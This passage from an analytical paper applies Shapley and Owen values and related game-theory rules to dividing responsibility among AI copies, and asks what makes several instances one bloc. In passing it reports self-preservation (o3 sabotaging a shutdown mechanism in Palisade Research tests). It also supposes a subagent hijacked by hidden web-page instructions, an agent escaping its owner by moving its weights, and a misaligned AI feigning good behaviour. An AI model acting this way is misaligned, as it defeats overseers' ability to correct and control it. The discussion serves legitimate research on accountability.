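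Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga think equal treatment of blocs suits negotiations between representatives with equal bargaining power. They think size should count where it adds to a bloc's power, as when political parties join forces in a parliament but keep their separate rights to propose laws.

The same distinction applies to copies. If one decision caused all nine confirmations, the operator dealt with one decision-maker, and counting the AI once is reasonable. If each copy examined its own check and could have refused independently, the AI side had nine opportunities to stop the payment, and the case for 9/10 is much stronger. But copies that independent may not belong in one bloc. Size-weighted blocs are a compromise for players who are one party for some purposes and separate for others.

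### Weighting blocs by size

The weighted Shapley value uses the players' weights to set the probability of each order of arrival, instead of making all orders equally likely. It picks the last player to arrive with probability proportional to weight, then picks the second-to-last from the remaining players in the same way, and so on. Levy and McLean applied this to blocs in 1989. If a bloc's weight is its number of members, the AI bloc in the nine-copies example has weight 9 and the operator has weight 1. The AI bloc then arrives last with probability 9/10, so its share is 9/10 again.

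Vidal-Puga's rule gives each bloc the same total as Levy and McLean's rule but divides it differently among the members. Levy and McLean's rule calculates a subgroup's claim using the full bloc's weight, while Vidal-Puga's uses the subgroup's size.

Both rules make the AI's share depend on the number of copies again. When every player is necessary, a pooled bloc of k copies gets k/(n + k − 1), the same share the copies would get without pooling. If the payment carries a penalty of 100, the AI pays 50 if it makes all the confirmations as one instance and 90 if it makes them as nine copies. Under the Owen value, it pays 50 in both cases.

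When blocs are weighted by size, even an idle copy can raise its bloc's share. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga work through a game in which players 1 and 2 are both necessary and player 3 contributes nothing but belongs to player 2's bloc. The Owen value gives 1/2 each to players 1 and 2 and nothing to player 3. With size weights, player 2's bloc gets 2/3. Levy and McLean's rule assigns all of that to player 2. Vidal-Puga's rule divides the extra 1/6 equally between players 2 and 3, so player 2 gets 7/12 and player 3 gets 1/12.

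In bargaining, a partner who contributes nothing can still affect the outcome. Somebody who must consult a spouse before agreeing to a deal may get better terms. After the 2001 election in the Basque Country, a party whose three seats could not change the result of any vote still joined the government. Neither example justifies blaming an AI more because somebody started a copy that did nothing.

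Size weights also treat interchangeable copies as if each were indispensable. Kalai and Samet gave a formal reason for using size as the weight in 1987. If the players stay separate but the game is changed so that a bloc's members produce nothing unless all of them are present, the members' ordinary Shapley values add up to the bloc's size-weighted share. In the nine-copies example, every copy is in fact needed. But if any single copy could have made all the confirmations, the size-weighted share would still be 9/10, because the bloc-level game is the same, although the copies would get only 1/10 in total if they were counted separately. The table compares the AI's total under the three treatments.

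| What the harm needs | Copies counted separately | Pooled, blocs count equally (Owen) | Pooled, blocs weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator and all nine copies | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| The operator and any five copies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| The operator and any one copy | 1/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| Any three units of work (three-copy example) | 3/5 | 1 | 1 |

Size weights still undo the dilution in the three-copy example (last row), because the outsiders are null players under any weights once the copies are pooled.

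An overseer could weight a bloc by a quantity that copying leaves unchanged, such as the amount of work the AI did, instead of by the bloc's size. If the AI did nine of the ten units of work behind the payment, its share would be 9/10 whether it ran as one instance or nine. That would address the operator's complaint without rewarding or punishing the use of copies. But someone would have to decide how many confirmations by an AI equal one release of money by a person, and that decision would directly set the shares.

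### How far splitting can move a share

Aziz and colleagues prove limits on how much a player can gain or lose in a weighted voting game by splitting in two. They measure power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value in games where each group either wins or loses. Suppose there are n players, and one of them, whose share is φ, divides its votes between two identities with shares φ′ and φ″. The total number of votes and the threshold stay the same. Then

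$$\frac{2}{n+1}\,\varphi\;\le\;\varphi'+\varphi''\;\le\;\frac{2n}{n+1}\,\varphi$$

The lower limit comes from counting orders. If the single player completes the harm in some order, and its two copies replace it side by side, then one of the copies completes the harm, whichever comes first. So each such order produces at least two orders in the new game in which a copy completes the harm. The new game has n + 1 times as many orders, which gives the factor 2/(n + 1).

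The upper limit is reached when a harm requires every unit of everyone's work, as in the example where three systems do six units and the harm requires all six. The lower limit is reached when everyone does two units and the harm requires one unit less than the total, as when the harm in that example requires only five.

The limits are reversed for an overseer who pools two copies. Pooling multiplies their share by at least (n + 1)/(2n), which is always more than half, and by at most (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of players after pooling. With ten players after pooling, the new share is between 0.55 and 5.5 times the original.

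These limits apply only to all-or-nothing harms with a fixed threshold, and only to splits into exactly two. With more copies, the AI's share can change much more. In another example from Aziz and colleagues, an AI and an outsider would each do N units of work, and the harm needs N + 1. The AI gets 1/2 as a single instance but only 1/(N + 1) as N copies, because the outsider completes the harm unless the outsider arrives first. This is the row of the table where any one copy is enough. Pooling lowers the share in an example from Gafni and colleagues, where one player with k votes and k players with one vote each must all agree. Applied to harm, with the AI as the player with k votes, the AI gets 1/2 if it runs as k copies and 1/(k + 1) if it is pooled. With ten copies, pooling cuts its share from 1/2 to 1/11.

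Gafni and colleagues do find a limit for cases where the outsiders are small. They call a player big if it has more than one vote, and prove that the big players' joint power is at most twice their proportion of the votes. Suppose an AI is the only party that does more than one unit of work. If it runs as one-unit copies, all players are identical and its total equals its proportion of the work. Splitting in this way can therefore reduce its share by at most half, and the family of harms at the start of this section comes arbitrarily close to that limit. The AI in the N-copies example loses far more because the outsider is also big and gains what the AI loses.

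The 2021 paper conjectures that a similar limit holds when several big players split in any way they like, so that together they would still keep at least half of their joint power. A computer search through 5.8 million small games, with about 1.2 billion combinations of splits, found no exception, and the largest loss was a factor of 1.96. The paper gives no proof and reports that the conjecture is hard to prove even in restricted cases.

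Aziz and colleagues generated random voting games with 5 to 24 players and tried every whole-number split of a player's votes between two identities. More than 95% of the games had at least one split that raised the player's share, but such splits were always under 40% of those tried, and in most settings over 70% of splits lowered the share. If harms were like these games, pooling two copies would usually raise their share. But the games had players of similar size and a threshold drawn at random, and there is little reason to expect the same pattern in harms caused by AI systems.

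### Why a better rule for individual players is not enough

Knudsen and Østerdal show that, under modest conditions, there is no rule under which splitting and merging never matter. Such a rule would make grouping unnecessary. They consider rules that divide the whole total and are anonymous, meaning that shares depend on what the players can do and not on their names. They call a rule merging-proof if players can never increase their joint share by merging into one player, and splitting-proof if a player can never increase its share by splitting into several.

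Their first proposition is that no anonymous rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof on balanced games. A game is balanced if the total can be divided so that every group gets at least what it could produce alone. Many responsibility games are not balanced, such as those where either of two players could have caused all the harm. The result still applies to any rule meant for every responsibility game, because some of those games are balanced.

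The proof uses a three-player game. Players 1 and 2 each produce 1 alone, and player 3 produces 2 alone. Players 1 and 2 produce 4 together, either of them produces 3 with player 3, and all three produce 6. Suppose a rule meets both conditions, so that merging never changes a joint share.

1. Merge players 1 and 2. The result is a game between a player who produces 4 alone and one who produces 2, with a total of 6. The same game arises from three identical players who produce 2 each, if two of them merge. Each of the identical players must get 2 by anonymity, so the merged player gets 4. In the original game, players 1 and 2 therefore get 4 between them. They are interchangeable, so each gets 2, and player 3 gets the remaining 2.
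2. Merge players 2 and 3 instead. The result is a game between a player who produces 3 alone and one who produces 1, again with a total of 6. This game also arises from four identical players if three of them merge. In that game, one player produces 1, two produce 2, three produce 3 and all four produce 6. Each of the four must get 1.5, so the merged player gets 4.5.

Players 2 and 3 therefore get a total of 4 if they stay separate and 4.5 if they merge, which contradicts the assumption that merging never changes a joint share. The Shapley value violates this assumption in a different case. It gives players 2 and 3 a total of 4 either way, but it gives three of the four identical players a total of 4.5 if they stay separate and only 4 if they merge.

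Knudsen and Østerdal assume that players want larger shares, while players who divide blame want smaller ones. This makes no difference to the result. When larger shares are better, merging-proofness requires the merged share to be no more than the sum of the separate shares, and splitting-proofness requires it to be no less. When smaller shares are better, the two requirements change places. Taken together, they demand in both cases that

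$$\text{merged share}=\text{sum of the separate shares}$$

and the proof uses nothing else about the players' motives.

A rule can still protect against one of the two manipulations. For example, if the total is blame and it is divided equally among all players, nobody can reduce their part by splitting, since each additional copy gets another equal share. But players can reduce their blame by merging, and somebody who did nothing gets as much blame as the main culprit.

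Burnat and Davidson's impossibility theorem is narrower but needs only one kind of manipulation. It concerns payments to the suppliers of a model's training data, who might register under several names. They prove that no payment rule can both give every registered name its exact Shapley value and ensure that no supplier gains by using more names. In their example, two suppliers are both necessary and get 1/2 each. One of them divides its data between two names so that the data is worthless unless all three names contribute. Each name then gets 1/3, so the supplier with two names gets 2/3.

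If the shares were blame, that supplier would have no reason to split, so the example doesn't carry over directly. The three-copy example works instead, because the AI in it reduces its share from 1 to 3/5 by running as copies. So no rule can both give every copy its exact Shapley value and ensure that running more copies never reduces an AI's blame.

The Owen value avoids both results because it uses more information. Knudsen and Østerdal's rules depend only on what each group of players can produce, and Burnat and Davidson's theorem concerns shares computed from the names as registered. The Owen value also depends on how the players are grouped, which is why an AI's total doesn't change with the number of copies in its bloc. But if two independent companies merge before the harm, the grouping changes and their joint share can change with it. And if the parties can choose the grouping that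 suits them, they can again manipulate the shares. Burnat and Davidson likewise compute shares for clusters of names, and they say that this requires additional information, such as trusted identities or reliable records of where the data came from.

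## What makes several AI instances one bloc

Reliable records are useful only to someone who already knows what puts two instances in the same bloc. The Owen value doesn't supply that criterion, because the blocs must be defined before it is calculated. There are five obvious possible criteria: the instances have the same weights, they work for the same owner or principal, they pursue a common goal, one of them created or directed the other, or they coordinated while causing the harm.

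The argument for pooling is that it gives the copies the share a single instance would have had for the same work. A good test should therefore select the players whom one actor could have replaced without changing who decided what, and no one else. Pooling lowers a bloc's share when a harm requires every player, so pooling two players who don't belong together would shift some of their responsibility onto others.

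### Five tests of membership

The most natural reading of "copy" is an instance with the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Instances with the same weights have the same dispositions, including any flaws. But pooling by weights gives the wrong result when two rival firms license the same model. If each firm's agent and an unconnected third party were all necessary for a harm, pooling the two agents would cut each firm's share from 1/3 to 1/4 only because its competitor had licensed the same model.

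It is also unclear how similar the weights of two instances must be for them to count as one AI. AI safety researchers distinguish models with identical weights from models that only share a pretraining run, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A developer might take one pretrained model and train it a little further in two separate ways, to produce an agent and the monitor that watches it. These two would count as one AI if shared pretraining is enough, but not if the weights must be identical. Even instances with identical weights can be trained toward opposed goals. For example, a developer could train one model to play three sides of a game, rewarding each side's moves only by that side's score.

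*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to tell one AI mind from another, reviews the units that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered. He rejects the model as the unit partly because a model stays the same during a conversation while an instance changes. He proposes the "thread" instead, a sequence of instances in which each takes over the conversational context from the last. Under that view, copies in separate conversations are separate individuals even if one instruction started them all, so the thread is too small a unit for pooling. However, Chalmers is asking where a mind might be, and a court could still pool several minds that carried out one decision.

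An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Grouping instances by owner or principal identifies who stood to gain and who will have to pay. This test is hard to improve on if the shares are used only for billing, since a firm pays for all its instances anyway and its total shouldn't depend on how many it ran. But "owner" could mean the developer, the company that deployed the model or the user. The test also fails when an agent has escaped its owner's control. A copy that has moved its weights to a stranger's server has no principal, so it would count as separate from the copies that helped it get there.

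Grouping by shared principal can also put separate decisions in one bloc. Suppose a firm runs one model to do a job and a second, independent model to check the result. If both fail, the firm pays for both, but its engineers need to know that two decisions went wrong. In the nine-copies example, the human who releases the payment might work for the firm that runs the AI. This test would then put all ten players in one bloc and give each of them 1/10, the same share they would get without grouping.

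Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue for a test by common goals in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, or give her own assets to Betty before a court can seize them. Only a penalty that falls on both will work, so the law should treat them as one agent.

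However, a common goal is not enough by itself to make several agents one bloc. Two agents that have never been in contact might try to take the same website offline for two users who both dislike it, but neither could call on the other for help. Goals with the same wording can also conflict. Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. For example, somebody who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does. Two copies instructed to "win this contract yourself" are therefore competitors, even though their instructions are identical.

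Whether models treat their copies as themselves is partly an empirical question. Arbel and colleagues cite July 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. The testers then told the models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Resistance increased in the models that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This evidence is thin, because such a dramatic prompt might increase resistance for other reasons.

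Descent, the fourth test, captures an agent's responsibility for what it starts. When an orchestrator starts a worker and tells it what to do, we would ordinarily call the work the orchestrator's doing, whichever model the worker runs on. The test fails when the worker stops following the orchestrator. For example, a subagent that reads web pages might find hidden instructions on one and begin to work for an attacker. The orchestrator created the subagent, but the attacker now directs it, so the test links it to both. Descent can also group too many systems together, because thousands of unconnected systems descend from any popular open model.

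The last test, coordination during the act, resembles the law of conspiracy. It distinguishes agents that carried out a plan together from agents whose actions happened to combine. But conspirators are still separate actors. If the pricing agents of two rival firms collude, each firm could have refused. If the harm required both firms and a third party, pooling the first two would reward them for conspiring by reducing their combined share of the responsibility.

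Grouping instances by whether they coordinate also leaves out some true copies. If an operator sends the same faulty instruction to nine copies, all nine can give identical approvals without exchanging a message. Some AI safety researchers argue that instances of one model could even follow a joint plan without communicating, because each could predict the others' actions from what it would do itself.

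### The tests applied to four cases

To see how far the tests disagree, consider four cases in more detail:

- Two rival retailers use the same model to set prices. Each agent works for its own firm's profit, and they have no contact.
- A bank uses one model to assess loans and a different one to write the contracts. They pass work back and forth, and neither directs the other.
- A firm's orchestrator hires an agent from another vendor, running on a different model, for one part of a task.
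- A developer fine-tunes a model and retires the old version. The new version finds its predecessor's notes and finishes the plan in them.

| Test | Same model, rival firms | Two models, one firm | Subagent from another vendor | Fine-tuned successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | No | No | Only the same pretraining run |
| Same owner or principal | No | Yes | For this task only | Yes |
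| Common goal | No | Yes | For this task only | Yes, for this plan |
| Descent | No | No | Yes, by direction | Yes |
| Coordination during the act | No | Yes | Yes | Only through the notes |

The rival retailers should stay separate, even though their agents are the only pair with identical weights. If a flaw in the model contributed to the harm at both firms, a court could add the developer as a player instead of pooling its customers. The bank's two models look like one bloc, at least for dividing the bill, even though they share neither weights nor a common ancestor. Identical weights are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for treating instances as one bloc.

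The tests answer different questions, so counting how many are met would not be a sensible rule. The principal matters most when deciding whom to bill. Goals and control matter more when a penalty is meant to change how agents behave. An engineer repairing the system needs to know which instances shared a flaw or followed the same instruction. The other two cases are harder because they can remain unresolved even when there is only one purpose.

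### A hired subagent

Anita Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that current rules on AI liability assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. An orchestrator chooses other companies' agents while it is running, so no human selected the combination. Under the product liability rules for component parts, a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it never specified. The rule that makes employers answer for their employees requires a principal who authorised the acts, and the chain of authorisation breaks when agents from several companies delegate to one another.

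Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law doesn't specify which of three companies can't use that defence when their systems interact. She suggests, among other things, a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. This is close to putting the hired agent in the orchestrator's bloc and assigning most of the responsibility to one member.

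Suppose a firm's orchestrator, its helper and an outsider were all necessary for a harm. If the helper is the firm's own copy, the firm and the outsider each get 1/2 of the responsibility. If the helper comes from another vendor and counts as a separate player, the firm, the vendor and the outsider get 1/3 each. If the vendor's helper counts as a member of the firm's bloc, the firm and the vendor get 1/4 each, and the outsider gets 1/2.

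The vendor and the hiring firm would therefore both prefer to be a single bloc in this case. How much the helper decided seems the best guide to whether they should be treated as one. If the helper only carried out detailed instructions, the outsider was in effect dealing with one actor. But if it chose its own methods and could have declined the task, there is a good argument for counting the vendor separately. Courts draw much the same distinction between employees and independent contractors.

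### A successor that finishes the plan

Replacing a model halfway through a plan can raise or lower the developer's share. If the old version, the new version and an outsider were each necessary, the two versions get 2/3 between them as separate players, whereas a single version in service throughout would have got 1/2. In the three-copy example, if the old version did two of the AI's three units and the new version did one, they get 2/3 in total, whereas a single version that did all three would have got 1.

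A routine update should not change anyone's responsibility for the same harm, which is a strong reason to put the old and new versions in one bloc. The thread view also supports this if the new version takes over the old one's conversation, but it gives no clear answer if only a file of notes survives. Grouping them also makes practical sense because a retired model can't respond to a penalty, so a share that belongs to it alone would influence nobody unless the developer or the successor answers for it.

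The reasons for treating two versions of a model as one bloc are weaker if the developer retrained the model to remove the tendency behind the plan. The new version might have completed the plan because it found the notes in a folder and followed them as it would any other instructions. In that case, two different decisions contributed to the harm, and an engineer should assess them separately, though the developer can still pay for both.

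The versions are grouped only for the responsibility game about this plan, and a new harm calls for a new grouping. If the old version also leaked a customer's data before its retirement, and the new version had nothing to do with that, the new version isn't a player in the game about the leak.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI authorised the connection to that network.

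Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action to a human principal, much as banks have to identify their customers. People who fear liability will try to hide that connection, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a company. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Grouping instances by principal requires only thin identity, while grouping them by goals also requires thick identity.

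They argue that thin identity isn't enough because the humans in charge can't foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. They compare this to a Walmart employee committing murder. Making only Walmart liable would not deter the one person who knew about the plan and could easily have prevented it. They think AI agents, too, will respond to penalties that make their goals harder to achieve.

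Thick identity is hard to establish by examining the agents. One agent may be a swarm that uses several companies' models and whose members can appear and vanish within seconds. An agent's weights, prompt and memory may all change over time, and a copy can inherit all or only part of the original's context. Nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and two instances that behave alike may have different goals.

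Their solution is to look at who controls resources. According to what they call the resource constraint thesis, an agent needs resources for almost any goal, above all computing power, which it needs to run. Whoever controls those resources has a reason to share them only with agents that will use them for the same ends. If people applying the law can see who shares control of the resources, they can find the boundary without discovering anyone's goals.

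### The A-corp

The proposed legal form is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans own it and must disclose their ownership, but AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. When the owners create one, they give a managing agent a private cryptographic key that lets it act for the A-corp. The manager can issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. In the home network example, one copy may inspect the settings but not change them, another may spend up to $100, and the other company's model may only read the settings and give advice. A public registry lets banks and other parties check each signature.

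An action belongs to the A-corp if somebody signed it with the key or one of the tokens. The A-corp can't defend itself by saying that a subagent exceeded its role, because subagents are not legally separate from it. This rule would supply a ready-made grouping for the Owen value, in which agents that act under one key form a bloc, regardless of how many there are or which models they use.

Arbel and colleagues expect these boundaries to follow the agents' goals. Managers have an incentive to be careful about which agents they give broad control, because a manager that gives it to an agent with other goals is likely to lose the A-corp's assets. A-corps whose managers choose badly will also run out of money, so the ones that remain will be coherent.

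Suppose one copy of a model is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it can start by letting the other copy research the price of a car to the airport, then extend that copy's permissions as trust grows.

In the four cases, the rival retailers would have separate A-corps and so form separate blocs. The bank's models would form one bloc if the bank put them under one key. The successor would belong to the same A-corp as its predecessor, since an A-corp, like an ordinary company, survives the replacement of all its parts. The hired subagent would act for the hiring firm whenever it used the firm's token. If the vendor ran the subagent under the vendor's own key and sold the result, the subagent would be a separate player.

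This boundary is based on control, and Arbel and colleagues accept that minor agents inside it may have other goals. It is therefore an imperfect test of common goals, but it arguably works better as a test of responsibility, because the manager could have refused the token.

An agent could register a new A-corp for each instance, and the grouping would then have no effect. The paper addresses this weakness only in a footnote, replying that registration and capital cost money and that splitting would get in the way of business. It notes that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a good answer to millions of A-corps but a weaker one to two or three. The paper also mentions people who hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries, and in the three-copy example the first split already reduces the AI's share from 1 to 2/3.

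Limited liability, which they favour as a default, adds another difficulty. The owners would lose no more than their stake unless a court set aside the corporate form because of fraud or too little capital. An A-corp could therefore bear all of the responsibility for a harm but pay for only a small part of it.

Arbel and colleagues answer three broader objections at more length. One is that they treat machines as people. They reply that they use "goal" and "want" only to describe behaviour. A court that makes the owners pay all the damages doesn't even need to assume that the machines behave as if they had goals.

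The second objection is that a misaligned AI could behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful. They reply that authorities can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that a profitable lawful path makes going rogue less attractive. But confiscation works only if courts can still enforce it when the AI goes rogue.

The third is that A-corps would let AI systems accumulate wealth and push humans aside. They think that the returns from automation will go somewhere with or without A-corps, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

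The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a similar worry about a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents, which Argentina's government sent to its Congress in May 2026. He warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to economic and political systems. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that the agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least give them names and assets the law can reach. They criticise the bill for leaving out registries, keys and the disclosure of owners. The bill makes a company liable for its agents' harms but gives victims no way to find out which company that is.

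Any grouping by key would have the same gap, because an agent with no key has no recorded bloc. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to solve this, because an accident victim never chose to deal with the agent, some agents will lie about their affiliation, and some customers prefer not to know. They conclude the law should eventually require A-corps for agents that take public-facing actions.

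### Whether there is one right boundary

The A-corp gives every action one owner. Others who work on AI safety doubt that there is a single correct answer to where one AI ends and the next begins. One comparison is with Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Cutting down a trunk kills a tree, but a botanist mapping the genes would find one organism.

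Besides weights, two AI instances can share a conversation, a memory store or a reward in training, and they may share some of these without the others. For example, two models from different companies could take turns in one conversation and receive a joint reward for the result, but have different weights. Two instances of one model could solve separate halves of a mathematics problem and share only the weights and the reward.

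Which link between instances matters most depends on what the shares of responsibility are for. If a developer uses them as penalties in training, the most important link is a common reward, because training pushes instances that have one to help each other. For instances already in service, shared memory matters more, since it may be their only way to carry a plan from one conversation to the next.

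As with other conclusions about AI, it is useful to check whether shares of responsibility change under different assumptions about what counts as one AI. In the payment example, if any five confirmations are enough, pooling the copies does not change their total share, so the court does not need to decide whether they are one AI. If the payment needs all nine confirmations, pooling changes their total substantially, and the court has to decide.

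### Groups at several levels

When one group lies inside another, there is no need to choose between them. A copy can belong to a team of instances that run one model, and the team can belong to a firm that runs several models. Owen mentioned such hierarchies in 1977, and Winter's *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989) defined a value for them that includes the Shapley and Owen values as special cases.

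A level structure is a sequence of nested groupings, as *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* (2024) defines it. The lowest level consists of single players and the highest of everyone together. Each level in between divides the groups above it into smaller ones. Winter's value applies Owen's idea again at each level, and random orders give the simplest description. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024), which adapts the rule to measure how useful pieces of training data are, states the condition: the members of every group, at every level, must arrive consecutively. Player i's share is then

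$$W_i=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{\pi\in\Omega}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where Ω is the set of orders that meet the condition, |Ω| is the number of such orders, and P with the indices i and π is the set of players who arrive before i in the order π.

Suppose firm X runs two models. Model M1 has two copies, a and b, and model M2 has one copy, c. There is one outsider, and the harm needs all four players. The shares follow from the top down:

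1. Firm X and the outsider are both necessary, so each gets 1/2.
2. Inside the firm, M1 and M2 are both necessary, so each gets half of the firm's 1/2, which is 1/4.
3. Inside M1, copies a and b get half of 1/4 each, which is 1/8. Copy c is alone in M2 and keeps the whole 1/4.

The random orders give the same result. Only eight of the 24 orders keep the firm's members together and M1's members together. The harm occurs when the last player arrives, and that player is the outsider in four of these orders, c in two, and a and b in one each.

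The next table compares this with simpler groupings of the same four players.

| Grouping | a | b | c | Outsider | Firm X in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| By model only | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| By firm only | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| By firm, then by model | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The firm's total share depends only on the highest level at which it shares the blame with others, so how X divides its instances among models doesn't affect the outsider. It does affect the developers of M1 and M2 if X tries to recover money from them. With the firm as the only bloc, M1's developer would face a share of 1/3 and M2's developer 1/6. With the extra level, each faces 1/4, regardless of how many copies of each model X started.

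*On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* also considers a simpler rule that divides the total equally among the groups at each level. Here it gives the same shares as Winter's value only because every player is necessary. If b were idle, the simpler rule would still give b 1/8, while Winter's value would give b nothing and a the full 1/4.

Level structures are fairly new to machine learning. The 2022 survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* suggested using them to value data and noted that the field had not yet adopted them.

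### Groups that overlap

A level structure works only if its groups nest, and the links between AI instances often cut across each other. Suppose firm X runs copy a of model M1 and copy c of model M2, while a rival firm Y runs copy d of model M1. The harm occurs only if all three copies act. If the court groups them by firm, a and c each bear 1/4 of the responsibility and d bears 1/2. If it groups them by model, a and d each bear 1/4 and c bears 1/2. Firm X's total is therefore 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. No level structure can contain both groupings, because the firm X and model M1 groups share copy a, but neither contains the other.

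The Owen value does not allow this either. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) points out that the value assumes every player belongs to exactly one bloc. According to the paper, models that combine blocs with "fuzzy" participation, where a player can take part to some degree, keep the same assumption.

Albizuri, Aurrecoechea and Zarzuelo (2006), in *Configuration values*, dropped that assumption and extended the Owen value to groups that may overlap, again using random orders. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review of ways to measure people's importance in a network, presents their rule as the version of the Owen value for overlapping communities.

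Any rule of this kind has to specify when a player who belongs to two groups arrives. In the example, suppose the two overlapping groups, firm X and model M1, arrive in random order. If copy a enters with whichever group comes first, another player always arrives after it, so a never completes the harm and gets 0, while c and d get 1/2 each. If a waits for the later group, it gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. A share of 0 is hard to defend when the harm could not have happened without a. A share of 1/2 is hardly easier to defend, since a did no more than c or d and bears twice as much responsibility because it belongs to two groups.

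*Values and coalition configurations* offers more flexible rules, which weight each player's membership of each group. A court could use such weights to treat a copy as mainly part of its firm and only slightly part of its model family. But it would need a basis for the weights, and none of the five tests produces a number. Running the Owen value twice may be more practical, once with players grouped by firm to decide who pays and once with players grouped by model to decide what to repair.

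## Inferring the groups from evidence, and what errors cost

Both calculations need evidence about which instances belong together. Because that evidence will sometimes be wrong, they will sometimes treat a copy as a separate player or merge an outsider into a bloc. The most detailed work on forming groups from imperfect evidence before computing shares is by Burnat and Davidson, who want to stop sellers in the market for training data from earning more by registering under several names.

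### The quotient semivalue mechanism

They call their method the quotient semivalue mechanism. A semivalue is a rule that averages what a player adds to each group, with weights that depend only on the group's size. The Shapley value is one example. "Quotient" means that the players are groups, as in the quotient game. The method has five steps:

1. The market's operator compares the data items that sellers submit, such as images or documents, and links two items if the evidence suggests that one is a copy or variant of the other. The evidence could be identical files, a similarity score above a threshold or a record of a common source.
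2. Items that a chain of links connects form a cluster, even if some pairs in it have no direct link.
3. The operator reduces each cluster to a standard form, its representative. The simplest version keeps one copy of every duplicated item, so that repeating an item can't increase its influence.
4. The clusters become the players. The value of a set of clusters is how much a model improves by training on their representatives, and the operator computes each cluster's Shapley value.
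5. Each cluster's value goes to the names that contributed to it, in fixed fractions.

A registered name i therefore receives

$$p_i=\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\varphi_k$$

where φₖ is the value of cluster k and a with the indices i and k is the fraction of it that goes to i.

The fourth step is the first stage of the Owen value. The fifth step is simpler than Owen's second stage because it does not consider what a contributor could have achieved with players outside the cluster. Unlike the Owen value, the fifth step also allows one name to receive shares from several clusters.

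### Exact protection and the error bound

The mechanism protects fully against extra names when two conditions hold. The extra names must not change the clusters or their representatives, and in every cluster, the fractions that go to a seller's names must add up to the fraction the seller would have received under one name. The seller's total then stays the same, because it is the sum of the same cluster values in the same proportions.

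Equal sharing among names can break the second condition. If a seller shares a cluster with one other seller, it gets 1/2 of the cluster's value under one name but 3/4 under three names. A bloc that contains all of an AI's copies and nobody else meets the condition because the copies' fractions add up to 1.

For imperfect evidence, Burnat and Davidson prove a limit on how far the seller's total can move:

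$$\lvert\text{change in total}\rvert\;\le\;A+L+D+2K\eta$$

- A, the allocation leakage, is the change in the seller's fraction of each cluster, multiplied by that cluster's value and added up.
- L, the escaped mass, is the value of clusters that contain the seller's data but match no cluster from the honest case.
- D, the drift, is the change in the values of the clusters that do match.
- The last term covers estimation error. K is the number of clusters after the manipulation, and η is the largest error in any cluster's estimated value.

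The limit applies only if each of the seller's original clusters has its own match after the manipulation, so it doesn't cover merging two of them.

Burnat and Davidson consider sellers who want more, but the limit holds in both directions, so it also covers an AI that wants less blame. In the three-copy example, the true bloc's share is 1. If the evidence misses one copy, the remaining pair gets 1/2 and the missed copy gets 1/6. If the pair is matched to the true bloc, the drift is 1/2, the escaped mass is 1/6 and the other terms are 0. The limit is therefore 2/3, while the AI's total falls by 1/3, from 1 to 2/3.

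The limit is loose for blame because the missed copy's share still counts toward the AI's total, which offsets part of the fall. If no share is negative, that total can fall by at most the sum of the leakage, the drift and the estimation error, which is 1/2 here.

### What the experiments found

Burnat and Davidson tested the mechanism on simulated markets. In the main experiment, eight sellers each had 60 examples for a four-class classification task, and a dataset's value was the accuracy a simple classifier gained from it. One seller cheated. Its manipulation gain is its total payment under all its names divided by its payment when honest. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

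| What the seller does | No clusters | Clusters from similarity | Clusters from true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads duplicates or near-duplicates over several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Divides its data among three names without duplicates | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

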